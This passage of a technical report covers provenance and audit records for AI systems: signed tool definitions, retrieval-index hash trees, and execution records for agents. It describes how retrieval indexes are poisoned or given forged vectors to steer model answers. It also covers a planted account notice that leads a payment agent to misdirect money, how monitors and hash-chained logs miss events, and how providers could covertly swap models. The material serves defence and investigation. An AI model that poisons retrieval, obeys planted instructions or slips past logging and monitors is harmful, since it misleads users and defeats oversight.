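A card is also a weaker guide to behaviour than a tool descriptor. A claims lookup normally does the same thing with the same request, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent can respond differently to identical inputs. A signed card could describe an agent's purpose accurately and still be a poor guide to what the agent will do with a particular task.

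Acharya and Gupta's MCPSHIELD design has four layers, one of which is cryptographic attestation of tools. Attestation is meant to protect a tool's integrity, but many attacks use tools that nobody has altered. For example, an agent might read a private file with one unaltered tool and email it with another. The other three layers therefore limit what each tool may do, track where data goes, and enforce rules while the agent is working.

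Acharya and Gupta list 23 types of attack and compare them with 12 existing defences. No single existing defence covers more than 34% of the types (about eight). They put MCPSHIELD's coverage at 91% (about 21) but call that figure theoretical. It counts the attack types the design addresses, so it weights rare and common attacks equally and does not show how often a working system would stop them.

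In late 2026, few of these schemes are available to an ordinary MCP user:

| Scheme | What it signs or checks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tool definition | nothing | in wide use |
| MCP Registry | publisher's name and, for most package formats, its link to a package | in use as a preview |
| ETDI | definition, version and permissions | proposal with demonstration code |
| mcp-attested | server's identity and data clearance | part of Metere's company's product |
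| MCPSHIELD | tools, with three further layers | reference design |
| A2A agent card | an agent's description of itself | signing is part of the protocol |

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes how a registry could support ETDI by storing providers' public keys, signed definitions and a log of changes. The official registry's entries have no place for signed tool definitions, so a client would have to get them from each provider before checking them.

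The insurer can start pinning even if Birch signs nothing, because its client can hash the descriptors that staff have approved and refuse any that change. Without a signature, staff won't know whether a changed descriptor came from Birch or from an intruder on Birch's server, so they should ask Birch before they approve it.

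## Provenance of a retrieval index

The insurer's script rebuilds the retrieval index every night, and a busier company might update its own every hour, while Birch might edit a tool description only a few times a year. Unless someone kept a copy, the version of the index used for the bad medical advice no longer exists. A provenance record therefore has to describe one particular version of the index, including how the original documents were processed into the text the model received.

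### Steps in building an index

The insurer's script works roughly like this:

1. It collects documents, such as policy terms from an internal system and health leaflets from a list of allowed websites.
2. It splits each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
3. It runs each passage through an embedding model to get its embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers.
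4. It stores the text and vectors in a database, often in compressed form and with links between neighbouring vectors to speed up searches.
5. On later runs, it adds, replaces and deletes passages.

The same embedding model turns each customer's question into a vector, and the database usually returns the passages whose vectors are at the smallest angle to it.

| Step | What to record | What an investigator can do with it |
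|---|---|---|
| Collection | digest, source and download time of each document | find the original |
| Splitting | program version, passage length, position in the document | see what came before and after the passage |
| Embedding | digest and settings of the embedding model | recompute the vector |
| Storage | access rules, insertion time, compression settings | work out who could have retrieved the passage, and when |
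| Updating | time of each replacement or deletion, and who made it | reconstruct an earlier version |

The splitting settings are easy to overlook, but they could explain the insurer's incident. Suppose a clinic's leaflet has the line "If your doctor has told you to pause treatment before surgery:" followed by "Stop taking the tablets two days beforehand." If the script splits the leaflet between these lines, the second passage reads as an instruction for everyone to stop taking the tablets, even though the clinic's document is correct and nobody has tampered with anything.

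The embedding model's digest matters because vectors from two different models are not comparable. If the insurer switched models in March and re-embedded only the new documents, searches would get worse without producing any error.

### Signing an index that changes every hour

Suppose the insurer starts adding claims bulletins every hour and signs a single digest of the whole index. Each bulletin changes the digest, so the script has to rehash and re-sign the index 24 times a day. As with a dataset archive, a single digest can't be used to check one passage on its own. The signing also has to run unattended, so the script would sign whatever the index contained, including a passage an intruder had added a few minutes earlier.

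There are three more practical methods, and a company can combine them:

| Method | What a verifier can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed snapshot, for example every night | that a complete copy matches that night's version | changes between snapshots leave no trace |
| Signed record for each passage | one passage, as soon as it is in the index | a deleted passage leaves no gap |
| Hash tree with a signed root | that one passage belonged to a particular version | someone has to publish and keep every root |

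*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search service that publishes a new commitment each time its database changes, creating a history of numbered versions. The application must establish which version is current, for example through a transparency log. Without that step, a service could answer from last month's index and still give a valid proof that the answer came from that index.

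Provenance records for individual passages suit an index that changes constantly. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) cites VectorPin, which signs each vector together with its text and the embedding model's identity. An intruder could not alter a signed passage unnoticed, but could delete one, such as a warning to customers not to stop their medicine, and the remaining signatures would still verify.

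Feretzakis and Papaspyridis use signed update packs that list which passages to add, replace or delete. One key is enough to add a passage, but several editors have to sign a replacement or deletion. In tests on a small offline device, these and other checks rejected all 12 structural attacks on the update process. The signing rule makes sense for protecting existing text, but an attacker trying to poison the index usually wants to add passages, which requires only one key.

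### A hash tree with four passages

A hash tree is the same structure that speeds up hashing on a GPU, with passages instead of blocks of weights. Take an index with four passages, where H is a hash function and h1 is the digest of passage 1's record, including its text, vector, source and other fields:

```
                     root = H(A || B)
                    /                \
         A = H(h1 || h2)        B = H(h3 || h4)
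           /        \             /        \
         h1          h2         h3          h4
      claims       opening    surgery     travel
      form         hours      leaflet     cover
```

The insurer signs the root together with a version number and a time. To prove that the surgery passage was in this version, it hands over the passage's record, the digests h4 and A, and the signed root. The verifier then computes:

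```
h3    =  H(record of passage 3)
B     =  H(h3 || h4)
root  =  H(A || B)
```

If the result matches the signed root, the passage was in that version. The verifier never sees the other three passages.

Now the insurer replaces the surgery passage with one that keeps the condition about the doctor. This changes only h3, B and the root, so the script computes three hashes and signs the new root. The old proof still works against the old root, so the insurer can still show that the faulty passage was in Tuesday's index. A proof for the claims form under the new root must contain the new B, even though the form hasn't changed.

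Doubling the number of passages adds only one digest to each proof, so proofs stay small as the index grows. For an index of a million passages, a proof needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) uses the same structure to let listeners verify separate pieces of a recording.

The insurer cannot use this tree to give a short proof that a passage was absent. If it sorts the passages by identifier, it can prove absence by showing two adjacent entries whose identifiers fall on either side of the missing one. Proofs of presence or absence cover only what was in the index, so staff also need a log of which passages the model received for a particular answer.

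### Vectors that do not match their text

A signature or hash tree can protect a vector from later changes, but it doesn't show that the embedding model produced that vector from that text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied an attack that exploits this gap. A dishonest publisher, or someone with write access to the database, leaves harmless text in place and gives it a vector close to that of an unrelated question.

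The obvious check is to compute the vector again and compare. Rounding differences rule out an exact match, as they do for training runs, so a verifier has to accept vectors within some angle of its own. The attacker can use that whole angle. Say a question lies 30° from the right passage and 33° from the attacker's. A verifier that accepts a cosine similarity of 0.99 allows a deviation of about 8°. The attacker turns the vector towards the question by that much, to 25°, and the wrong passage comes first. In general, the attack on a question works if

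```
angle to nearest wrong passage  -  angle to right passage  <  allowed deviation
```

These gaps are usually small, with medians between 2° and 7° in the five test collections. With one common embedding model and questions about Wikipedia articles, requiring a similarity of 0.99 left 75% of the questions open to attack, and requiring 0.999 left 25%. These figures count only questions for which the right passage originally ranked first.

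Compressed databases are harder to audit, because compression itself can move a vector by tens of degrees and an audit has to allow for that. On a compressed index of 57,638 documents, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis altered entries to change the results for 60 questions. All the altered entries passed the audit, and the attacker's document came first for 25% of the questions.

They also tested how the attack affected answers, using a small language model on a Raspberry Pi and a verifier that allowed a deviation of up to 25°. The attacker used a forged vector to make the system retrieve a note claiming that the requested information was not in the collection. Correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. When the verifier required a similarity of 0.999, the same attack barely changed the results.

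Their remedy is for the verifier to compute and compress each vector itself, then compare its codes with the publisher's. It accepts only borderline differences and stores its own codes in place of the publisher's. This removed all 60 altered entries. The insurer can simply ignore any vectors that come with a supplier's documents. Even the Raspberry Pi needed only 73 seconds to embed 1,745 passages with a small model.

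### Origin and truth

The insurer's staff might want to know whether the surgery passage is the one the script originally stored, whether it came from the clinic, and whether it is safe to act on.

A digest or membership proof shows whether the passage is the one the script stored. It is a little harder to show that the passage came from the clinic. If the clinic signs its leaflets, staff can check the signature. Most websites don't sign their pages, so the evidence is usually the insurer's own record that its script downloaded these bytes from the clinic's address over a connection with a valid certificate. Staff then have to trust the script and whoever controls it, but the record is still reasonable evidence that the passage came from the clinic.

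No provenance record can show whether the advice is true or safe. A pharmacist has to read it, preferably alongside the full leaflet, because the passage became dangerous only when it was split from the rest of the text.

### Poisoned passages from genuine sources

Poisoning an index is easier than poisoning training data, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack in which the attacker picks a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI. The attacker then writes texts with two parts, one meant to get the text retrieved for that question and the other meant to make the model give the false answer. With five such texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The attacker had no access to the collection,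 the retrieval software or the model.

A year later, in *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran this attack and others on GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model. Some of the attacks cause false answers and others cause refusals. Success rates ranged from 69% to 100% across nine attacks and five collections.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a typical company. Zhang and colleagues planted five texts per question, and their system retrieved five passages, so the attacker could fill the model's entire context. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to outnumber the legitimate passages.

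Automatic filters have done poorly. On one collection in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a filter for improbable wording missed every poisoned text from all nine attacks. RobustRAG, a defence that answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers, fails if more than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried to detect updates that subtly change a fact, using a model that classifies whether two sentences contradict each other. It scored 0.18 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, because it classified near-copies with one altered fact as agreeing with the original. A check for near-copies scored 0.998, but an attacker can defeat it by rewriting the whole passage.

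Provenance checks don't show whether a passage is true. Zou and colleagues point out that an attacker can edit Wikipedia pages or publish a malicious website, and that an insider can add text to a company's private collection. Suppose someone steals an editor's password at a pharmacy website on the insurer's list and changes a page to say that patients can safely stop a certain medicine. The script downloads the page that night from the right address, with a valid certificate. It records the correct digest, computes the vector correctly and adds the passage to the signed tree, so every check succeeds.

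The insurer's policy was too weak because it accepted anything from an allowed site. For medical topics, it could accept only pages that a pharmacist has read. The records make this practical, because the script can compare tonight's digests with last night's and send the pharmacist only the pages that changed.

### Tracing a bad answer to its passages

If a poisoned passage gets into the index, staff have to find it before it misleads more customers. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) claims to be the first work on this task. After a user reports a wrong answer, its system, RAGForensics, uses a language model to identify the passages responsible.

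Zhang and colleagues found that this worked well against attacks that cause false answers but often failed against those that cause refusals. For one attack, called Phantom, it missed 79% of the poisoned passages in one collection and 87% in another. Instructions in the poisoned passages also misled the judging model.

Their own system, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's opinion of the text:

1. It ranks all passages by similarity to the customer's question and divides the ranking into groups of five.
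2. It gives the model one group at a time and notes whether the wrong answer comes back. It stops once half of the groups have failed to reproduce it. If the first group reproduces the answer and the second doesn't, ten passages remain under suspicion.
3. It scores each of these passages on its similarity to the question, on how well a smaller model can predict the question from the passage, and on how well that model can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question.
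4. It puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them and sorts the passages into two clusters. The cluster with the higher average is the suspect one.

In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless passages it examined and missed at most about 1% of the poisoned ones. After Zhang and colleagues deleted the flagged passages, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees.

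The low error rates apply to reports of real poisoning. Sorting into two clusters always produces a suspect cluster, even when the model itself caused the error, and Zhang and colleagues treat the cause of an error as a separate question. They also assume that users report honestly. Someone who wanted the clinic's warning removed could report a correct answer as wrong, so a person should read the flagged passages before anyone deletes them. A trace repeats the search, so to trace an answer from the spring, the insurer needs the index and embedding model from that day. With tonight's index, RAGOrigin might flag passages that weren't there when the model answered.

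*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) narrows the search to particular stretches of characters within a passage and tries to determine whether the retrieved text or the model caused the error. Searching at this level would help when an attacker has changed one sentence in a long page.

Citations don't reliably show which documents influenced an answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that even when every document is authentic and every citation refers to a passage the system retrieved, passages the answer doesn't cite can still influence it. An investigator who checked only the cited leaflet could miss the forum post beside it. The paper therefore calls for an audit trail of the documents that affected the answer.

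### Proving that a search was correct

So far the insurer runs its own searches. If it rents a search service, the provider could stop searching early to save money, rank a sponsor's pages higher or search an old index. The insurer would see only a list of passages.

A proof that the retrieved passages were the true nearest ones would have to check the distance from the question to every vector in the index. Qiu and colleagues consider that computation impractically large for the mathematical proofs they use. Large databases search approximately anyway, without comparing every vector, so researchers instead prove that the service followed the agreed approximate method on a particular index.

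*Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a method that builds a hash tree over the whole index. The service sends every entry it visited, with membership proofs, and the customer repeats the search on those entries. In one test with long vectors, the service had to send 77.61 megabytes for a single question, most of it vectors. The paper's own method, VIDA, replaces the vectors with short commitments and a proof of the distances, which cut the data transfer time by up to 99.2%. VIDA assumes that the index's owner is honest and only the service might cheat, which fits an insurer that rents space for its own documents.

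A provider that owns the documents may want to keep them secret. V3DB lets it answer queries normally and produce a zero-knowledge proof only if a customer disputes a result. The customer can check the proof in milliseconds. A correctly executed search can still miss the best match. On a standard test with a million image vectors, V3DB's more accurate setting ranked the true nearest vector first for 50% of queries, and on a harder test for 19%. An ordinary search of the same type did about equally well, so the loss comes from the approximate method, not the proof.

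*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the pipeline framework of that name, produces proofs for a more accurate kind of search that follows links between neighbouring vectors. With a suitable setting, it found the true nearest vector for more than 90% of queries in every test collection. Producing a proof took 0.8 seconds for one million vectors and 2.0 seconds for 100 million.

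Avramov and colleagues' proof covers the search but not the construction of the index. A provider could build an index in which no links lead to an unwelcome document, and then correctly prove that the search didn't find it. They mention that other techniques can check the links.

The insurer's collection is small enough that an auditor with a copy of the snapshot doesn't need any of this. Comparing a question with 50,000 vectors of 1,000 numbers each takes 50 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second, and the result is exact.

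### Evidence from deployed systems

Commercial services offer much less than these prototypes. Amazon, OpenAI and Google return source links with retrieved text, but Ansari found that none of the four vendors he reviewed provides cryptographic provenance for the documents in a collection. The model writes the citations, and someone with access to the logs could alter them without leaving evidence.

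The attack rates and tracing results also come from test collections that researchers poisoned themselves. These results cannot be used to estimate how many companies have poisoned indexes, or how well tracing would work after a real attack, when nobody has a list of the planted texts to check against.

Ordinary mistakes may well be more common than attacks. Avramov and colleagues cite production systems that gave wrong answers after retrieving outdated or erroneous content. The insurer's staff should therefore check the spring index for badly split leaflets and old pages as well as signs of an attacker.

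## Recording which model acted on which data

The insurer might have two versions of Alder's weights on its servers, twenty approved tools and an index of 50,000 passages. Even perfect provenance records for all of these would show only what was available to a model, not what it used to produce a particular answer. To find that out, staff need an execution record, which covers one model call or agent action and names the model, inputs, tools and outputs.

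An agent that pays bills may leave no record except a line on a bank statement, whereas a bad answer about medicines can at least be found in the conversation.

### The fields of an execution record

| Field | What the system stores |
|---|---|
| Model | digest of the loaded weights or, for a hosted model, the provider's version name |
| System prompt and settings | digest and version number |
| Tool descriptors | digest of each descriptor the model read |
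| Retrieved passages | digest of each passage, in order, and the index version |
| Input | the request and any earlier messages |
| Output | the answer, or the tool call with its arguments and result |
| Identity | the agent, and the person or system it acted for |
| Authorization | the rule or approval that permitted the action, with its version |
| Time | start and end, from a clock the agent cannot set |

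Unless the insurer also keeps copies of what the digests refer to, staff can tell that two calls used the same system prompt but can't read the prompt.

Readers can easily mistake a model's request to pay a bill, recorded in the output field, for the payment itself. For this reason, *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a format with four record types. A Decision record covers what the system approved, a Control record whether it sent or received the instruction, an Execution record what the executing service reports doing, and an Effect record what someone observed afterwards. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* makes a similar distinction and points out that a timeout can leave the outcome unknown. An agent that treats a timeout as a failure and tries again may pay the same bill twice.

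### A bad payment, traced back and forward

Suppose the insurer has a second agent, which pays repair bills. On 2 October 2026, a garage called Cedar Repairs complains that it is still waiting for 4,800 euros. The insurer's bank statement shows that the money was sent on 14 September, as payment 55190, to an account ending in 7702, but Cedar's account ends in 3115.

The payment service stores the number of the agent call behind each payment, so staff can look up this record:

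```
call              88213, on 2026-09-14 at 10:42:07 UTC
agent             repair-payments, acting for claims handler M. Keller
authorization     repair bills up to 5,000 euros, policy version 14
model             claims-assistant/weights   sha256  9c41e0...d27b
system prompt     version 31                 sha256  c80f5a...19de
tool descriptor   pay_bill                   sha256  27b9e4...a063
index             version 612                root    f3610c...8b7e
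passages          garage contract, part 4    sha256  60de92...7f15
                  notice of new account      sha256  ab47c8...02d9
input             "Pay Cedar's invoice for claim 30417."
output            pay_bill, account ending 7702, 4,800 euros
result            accepted, payment 55190
```

Staff open the stored copies of the two passages. The contract gives the account ending in 3115, and the notice asks customers to use the one ending in 7702 from now on. According to the index's records, the notice came from a PDF that someone uploaded to the insurer's garage portal on 11 September with Cedar's login. Cedar knows nothing about it, so somebody has probably stolen the password. The portal's access logs are the next place to look.

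The model's digest matches Alder's record for training run 4417. That identifies the model but doesn't show whether the notice or the model caused the wrong payment, because the execution record shows only that the model received the notice. Staff can test this by repeating the call with and without the notice, using a dummy payment tool so that nobody gets paid again. If the model chooses the wrong account in 19 of 20 repetitions with the notice and in none of 20 without it, that is strong evidence that the notice caused the payment. A single repetition would be much weaker evidence, since a model can give different outputs for the same input.

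Staff then search all the execution records for the notice's digest:

```
calls that received the notice         31
   payments to account ending 7702      5
   payments to account ending 3115      2
   calls without a payment             24
```

They can now try to recover the other four bad payments. Someone should also read the 24 calls without a payment, because the model may have given a claims handler the wrong account number.

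A search for the passage alone would miss three calls, because the script had split the PDF into two passages and those calls received only the other one. Staff find them by searching for every passage from the same source document. A search for the model's digest returns 46,000 calls. Staff don't need to review them all in this case, but they would if the model had also chosen the wrong account without the notice.

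Searching forward like this requires an index over the records, which is easy to overlook when designing a log. *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal from the software company JFrog, includes a way to find every session that used a given tool, model or MCP server. The insurer would have to make the records searchable by passage and source document as well.

### The same payment without the list of passages

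Suppose the system had recorded the index version but not the retrieved passages, which could easily happen if a separate service runs the searches. Staff could still prove that the notice was in version 612 of the index, but the records would not show that the model received it.

If they kept a snapshot of the index, they can repeat the search and see whether it returns the notice. This is fairly good evidence, but the agent may have reworded the request before searching, and an approximate search may not return the same passages twice. The 20 repetitions with the notice would then only test a guess about what was in the model's input.

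The model is very unlikely to have made up a full account number that matches the notice, so if the number appears nowhere else in the input, it almost certainly came from the notice. A bad answer about medicines would probably contain no such clue to its source.

The forward search is impaired more. Staff can find the five bad payments by searching the bank records for the account, and they can search the model's answers for the account number. But they cannot rule out that the notice had a less obvious influence on any of the calls that used an index version containing it, perhaps 2,600 calls over three weeks. For example, it may have led the model to tell a claims handler that Cedar's old account was closed.

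### Hash chains and missing events

The investigation also depends on nobody having altered the log. A common protection is a hash chain like the one in the Linux file log, where each new digest depends on all the earlier ones. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, use this form:

```
c(i) = H( c(i-1) || i || m(i) )
```

Here m(i) is the digest of record i, H is a hash function, and the chain starts from a fixed value c(0). Suppose the log has five records and an employee changes the account number in the second. This changes m(2), and therefore c(2) through c(5). Anyone who kept a copy of the old c(5), the head of the chain, can tell that the log has changed.

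Without such a copy, the employee can recompute the chain from record 2 onwards. The employee can also delete the last two records, since the first three still form a valid chain. Abak therefore lets a separate witness sign the head of the chain together with the chain's length and the time. If the witness signs every hour, an intruder can rewrite only the events since the last signature. The witness also has to be honest, because it could sign two different histories and show each to a different verifier. Detecting this requires a public transparency log or several witnesses.

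None of this helps with an event that never reached the log. Suppose an engineer pays a bill with a test script that bypasses the logging code. The next agent call gets the next number in the log, and the chain shows no gap. In *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, Khare lists several ways this can happen with coding agents. The logging may start after the session does, a child process may run without being logged, or a network request may bypass the proxy that records traffic. Khare built an open-source tool for recording agents and came to this view while talking to its users.

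The best check on a log is a record that someone else keeps. If the bank lists 212 payments for September and the insurer's log has 211, staff know that one is missing from the log and can find out which. This works for actions that are also recorded elsewhere. If an agent reads a customer's file and does nothing with it, there may be no second list to compare.

### Who signs, and what the signature shows

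Several designs put signatures on execution records, but their signers have very different knowledge of what happened:

| Design | Who signs | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| *Agentic process evidence* | the company's own logging program | this program linked these session logs to this outcome |
| AIREP | whoever produces each record, and optionally a witness | this party made this report, and nobody has since changed it |
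| TRACE | a key tied to attested hardware | a workload with this measurement reported this model, policy and tool use |
| KNOX | a key inside a trusted execution environment | a monitor with this measurement recorded these steps and checks |
| Signed reasoning blocks | the model provider | the provider's service can recognise the block as its own |

*Agentic process evidence* mainly concerns agents that write software, though it also covers support cases. Its signed statement records the outcome, the person accountable for it, any reviewers, and a digest of each session log. The logs and the signing key must be out of the agent's reach, because a transcript the agent can rewrite is weak evidence of what it did. The signature doesn't show that the logging program captured every session, and the format can't prevent someone from deleting a statement. A gate that refuses any change without a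 statement can make deletion less attractive.

AIREP is unusual in requiring every record to state what it covers and what it doesn't. The signature protects this statement from later changes, but the producer writes it, and Abak acknowledges that a dishonest producer can sign a false report. The format is more useful when different parties sign the records. If the insurer's agent signs the Control record and the bank's service signs the Execution record, an investigator can compare the digest of the authorised action in the first with the digest of the executed action in the second. If someone had changed the amount on the way to the bank, the digests would differ. In the Cedar case they would match, because the agent authorised exactly the payment that the bank made.

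TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) ties a record to the kind of hardware report that confidential VMs produce. OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that the company was contributing it to the foundation. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* contains a weights digest, a runtime measurement, a policy digest, the data label "confidential", and a digest of the log of three tool calls. It has no field for retrieved passages, so staff tracing the Cedar payment would need the tool log itself, which would help only if it included the search for passages.

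The sample record also gives a weights digest for a Claude model. Customers who use Claude through an API never hold the weights, so they could not compute the digest themselves and would have to trust the value Anthropic provides. A TRACE record doesn't prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful, and it doesn't include the model's chain of thought, according to *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026).

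KNOX goes further by also controlling the agent. It is meant for the regulatory sandboxes of the EU AI Act, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Before the agent reads any outside material, a planning model turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls. A monitor compares each call's tool, arguments and position with the list and blocks any call that differs. It records allowed and blocked calls in a hash chain, and one hardware signature covers the chain's head and the structure of the run. The evidence for each model call includes a digest of the weights, much as in Duddu and He's earlier inference statements.

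An exact comparison would block the repair agent's correct payment as well as the fraudulent one. The agent learns Cedar's account number only by reading the contract, so a plan made beforehand could not contain it. Duddu and colleagues accept that blocking harmless calls may make an agent less useful, but consider this tolerable in a sandbox, where regulators mainly want to know how often an agent strays.

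### Test results

KNOX is the most extensively tested of these designs. Duddu and colleagues ran 400 test cases across 40 simulated services, with three open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters as agents. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every one that followed it. This result is unsurprising, because the check is an exact comparison of hashes. The tools also returned placeholder responses, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the plan would work with real data.

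Checks that required judgement did worse. A language model decided whether each disclosure of personal data complied with European or US privacy rules. For one of the three agents, it blocked only 81.8% of the disclosures that broke the rules. For the other two, it blocked all of them, but also 4% and 10% of the permitted disclosures.

The monitor also can't observe what a tool does internally. In 100 tests with forbidden operating-system calls, the monitor alone stopped 74%, and adding limits enforced by the operating system stopped all of them. The hardware signature doesn't directly show that those limits were switched on, and Duddu and colleagues leave showing this for future work. A verifier could therefore have a genuine record of a run in which those limits were off.

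Building and signing the record added at most 0.42% to the running time with all four of KNOX's checks enabled. That figure excludes the overhead of the trusted execution environment itself. The design does not address physical attacks on the hardware.

There is much less evidence for the other designs. In AIREP's release test, all 54 commands succeeded, and an outside developer's verifier agreed with the expected result in 17 of 18 cases. Abak attributes the one disagreement to an error in the expected results. These tests show that two programs can interpret the same record identically. They don't measure speed or storage, and nobody has tested an outsider's record producer together with an outsider's verifier on the current version. *Agentic process evidence* describes its components but doesn't report them in operation. TRACE's reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks,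 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026). The downloads suggest interest but don't show how well the records work.

### Hosted models and substitution

The insurer can hash Alder's weights because it loads them itself. If it rents a model through an API, its execution record can contain only the version name that the provider returns. *Agentic process evidence* has separate fields for the model a program requested and the one the service used, but staff can spot a switch only if the provider declares it. *TOPLOC* (2025) lists several changes a provider could make without telling anyone, such as lowering the model's numerical precision to save money or adding a hidden system prompt.

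Using a model through a reseller means trusting another party. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services claiming compatibility with official model APIs, and traced their use in 187 research papers. AEX is a scheme for providing signed evidence that a particular response belongs to a particular request. This evidence would help the insurer if a gateway had rewritten its prompt or cut off the answer, but it would not identify the weights that produced the answer.

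A customer with a copy of the genuine weights can test a service without its help. Model equality testing collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from the customer's own copy, then asks whether the two sets could have come from the same source. It uses a function k that scores the similarity of two texts:

```
difference = average k(service, service) + average k(own, own)
             - 2 × average k(service, own)
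```

If all three averages are 0.6, the difference is 0. If answers from the two sources are less alike, with an average of 0.5, the difference is 0.2. The test then estimates whether chance could explain a difference that large.

According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, this test detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4%, using an average of ten samples per prompt. In a typical case, then, it would miss an altered model about 23% of the time. A provider can also make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model only occasionally. If it does so for 5% of calls, the chance that ten samples contain none of them is

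```
0.95^10 = about 60%
```

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) likewise describes substitution at low rates as undetectable from the visible text alone. More samples would help, but the test would still describe the service as a whole and could not show which model handled call 88213.

Customers of a closed model have no genuine copy to compare the service with, so they can only compare its answers with its earlier ones and look for drift. This helps an investigator who repeats a call from September and needs to know whether the model has changed since. If the insurer runs the same prompts every week and the answers shift in late September, repeating the Cedar call in October would be poor evidence of what happened on the 14th.

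Evidence about a single call requires the provider's cooperation. With TOPLOC, the provider supplies a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values during the call. Unlike an ordinary digest, the fingerprint tolerates small rounding differences. *TOPLOC* reports that it detected a changed model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy in its own experiments, but a provider might be able to design a substitution that passes the check.

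Mathematical proofs don't depend on such a tolerance, but they are slow. *From Models to Services* lists zkLLM, which can prove correct inference for models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per proof. That speed might be acceptable for a few disputed payments. FlashProve-Next aims to prove statements about large commercial models as they actually run, without revealing their weights or structure. Its proof would tie a response to the weights, hidden prompts and settings that the provider committed to, and would allow a small share of the computation to fall outside a set tolerance.

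### Privacy and retention

A complete execution record for the health assistant would make tracing possible, but it would also contain customers' sensitive questions about their medicines. The insurer can keep digests in the log and the texts in a separate, encrypted store with stricter access. If a customer asks for deletion, staff can then erase the text without breaking the hash chain. They lose part of the trail, though, because without the text, they can only use the digest to check a guess at the exact wording.

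Someone who can check guesses at the text against its hash also puts the customer at risk. The insurer should therefore add a secret random value before hashing, as with the message digests in inference statements, and delete that value along with the text. Abak considers such schemes reasonable but warns against replacing AIREP's standard digests with them without saying so, because other verifiers would misread them. He also points out that stable identifiers allow anyone with access, not just an investigator, to connect a customer's calls across systems.

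The EU AI Act will require some companies to keep logs. *Agentic process evidence* summarises the rules as amended in 2026. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product rules in Annex I. Each organisation has to work out whether its system is high-risk and whether the organisation itself is the provider or a deployer.

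The Act doesn't specify a format for agent sessions, so a company could keep six months of logs and still have no list of retrieved passages. Six months may also be too short. Cedar complained within three weeks, but a policyholder who stopped taking a medicine in the spring might not connect the harm with the assistant's answer until the following year. An insurer that wants to trace such cases would have to keep its records longer, as far as data-protection law allows.

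## What incident responders have established from provenance records

In the invented example, the insurer could trace Cedar's payment because its log had every field that staff needed, but real responders have had less complete evidence. In the investigations below, provenance records were most useful for finding out how a malicious release was published, and much less so for finding out whom it harmed.

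### Ultralytics: two routes into one package

Ultralytics makes a widely used Python library for running image-recognition models. In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Most mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The project used Trusted Publishing, which relies on the same kind of short-lived upload token as TanStack's releases. PyPI can also publish an attestation for each release.

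PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* and Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, give this sequence:

```
8.3.41, 8.3.42    malicious    attestations from the project's release workflow
8.3.43, 8.3.44    clean        the developers' repaired releases
8.3.45, 8.3.46    malicious    no attestations, no matching activity in the repository
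```

For the first two versions, the attestations and Sigstore's log showed that the project's own workflow had published the malware. Responders could therefore rule out a stolen upload token and search only the source code and the build. They needed other evidence to determine which of the two had been compromised, and a later investigation found that the attacker had targeted the build cache, as in the TanStack compromise.

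Some types of record narrow the search more than others. Martin-Jones explains in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that a basic publish attestation identifies the workflow that uploaded a release, while SLSA provenance also gives the repository and commit. With the commit, a responder can compare the package with its source. If the malware is only in the package, it got in during the build.

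The second round came about 36 hours later, according to Socket. PyPI found no attestations or repository activity for the new versions, and from that absence traced them to an unrevoked API token, possibly left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. Schulz and colleagues thought the attacker might also have taken over the chief executive's entire PyPI account. A missing attestation is consistent with either explanation, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as PyPI's upload logs.

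The chief executive, Glenn Jocher, wrote that the attack appeared to have "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Socket reports that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build the signing system, disputed this by pointing to the valid attestations on the compromised packages. Woodruff was right about the first round, when the signing worked normally on a compromised build. Anyone who believed Jocher would have looked for a flaw in PyPI instead of in the project's workflow.

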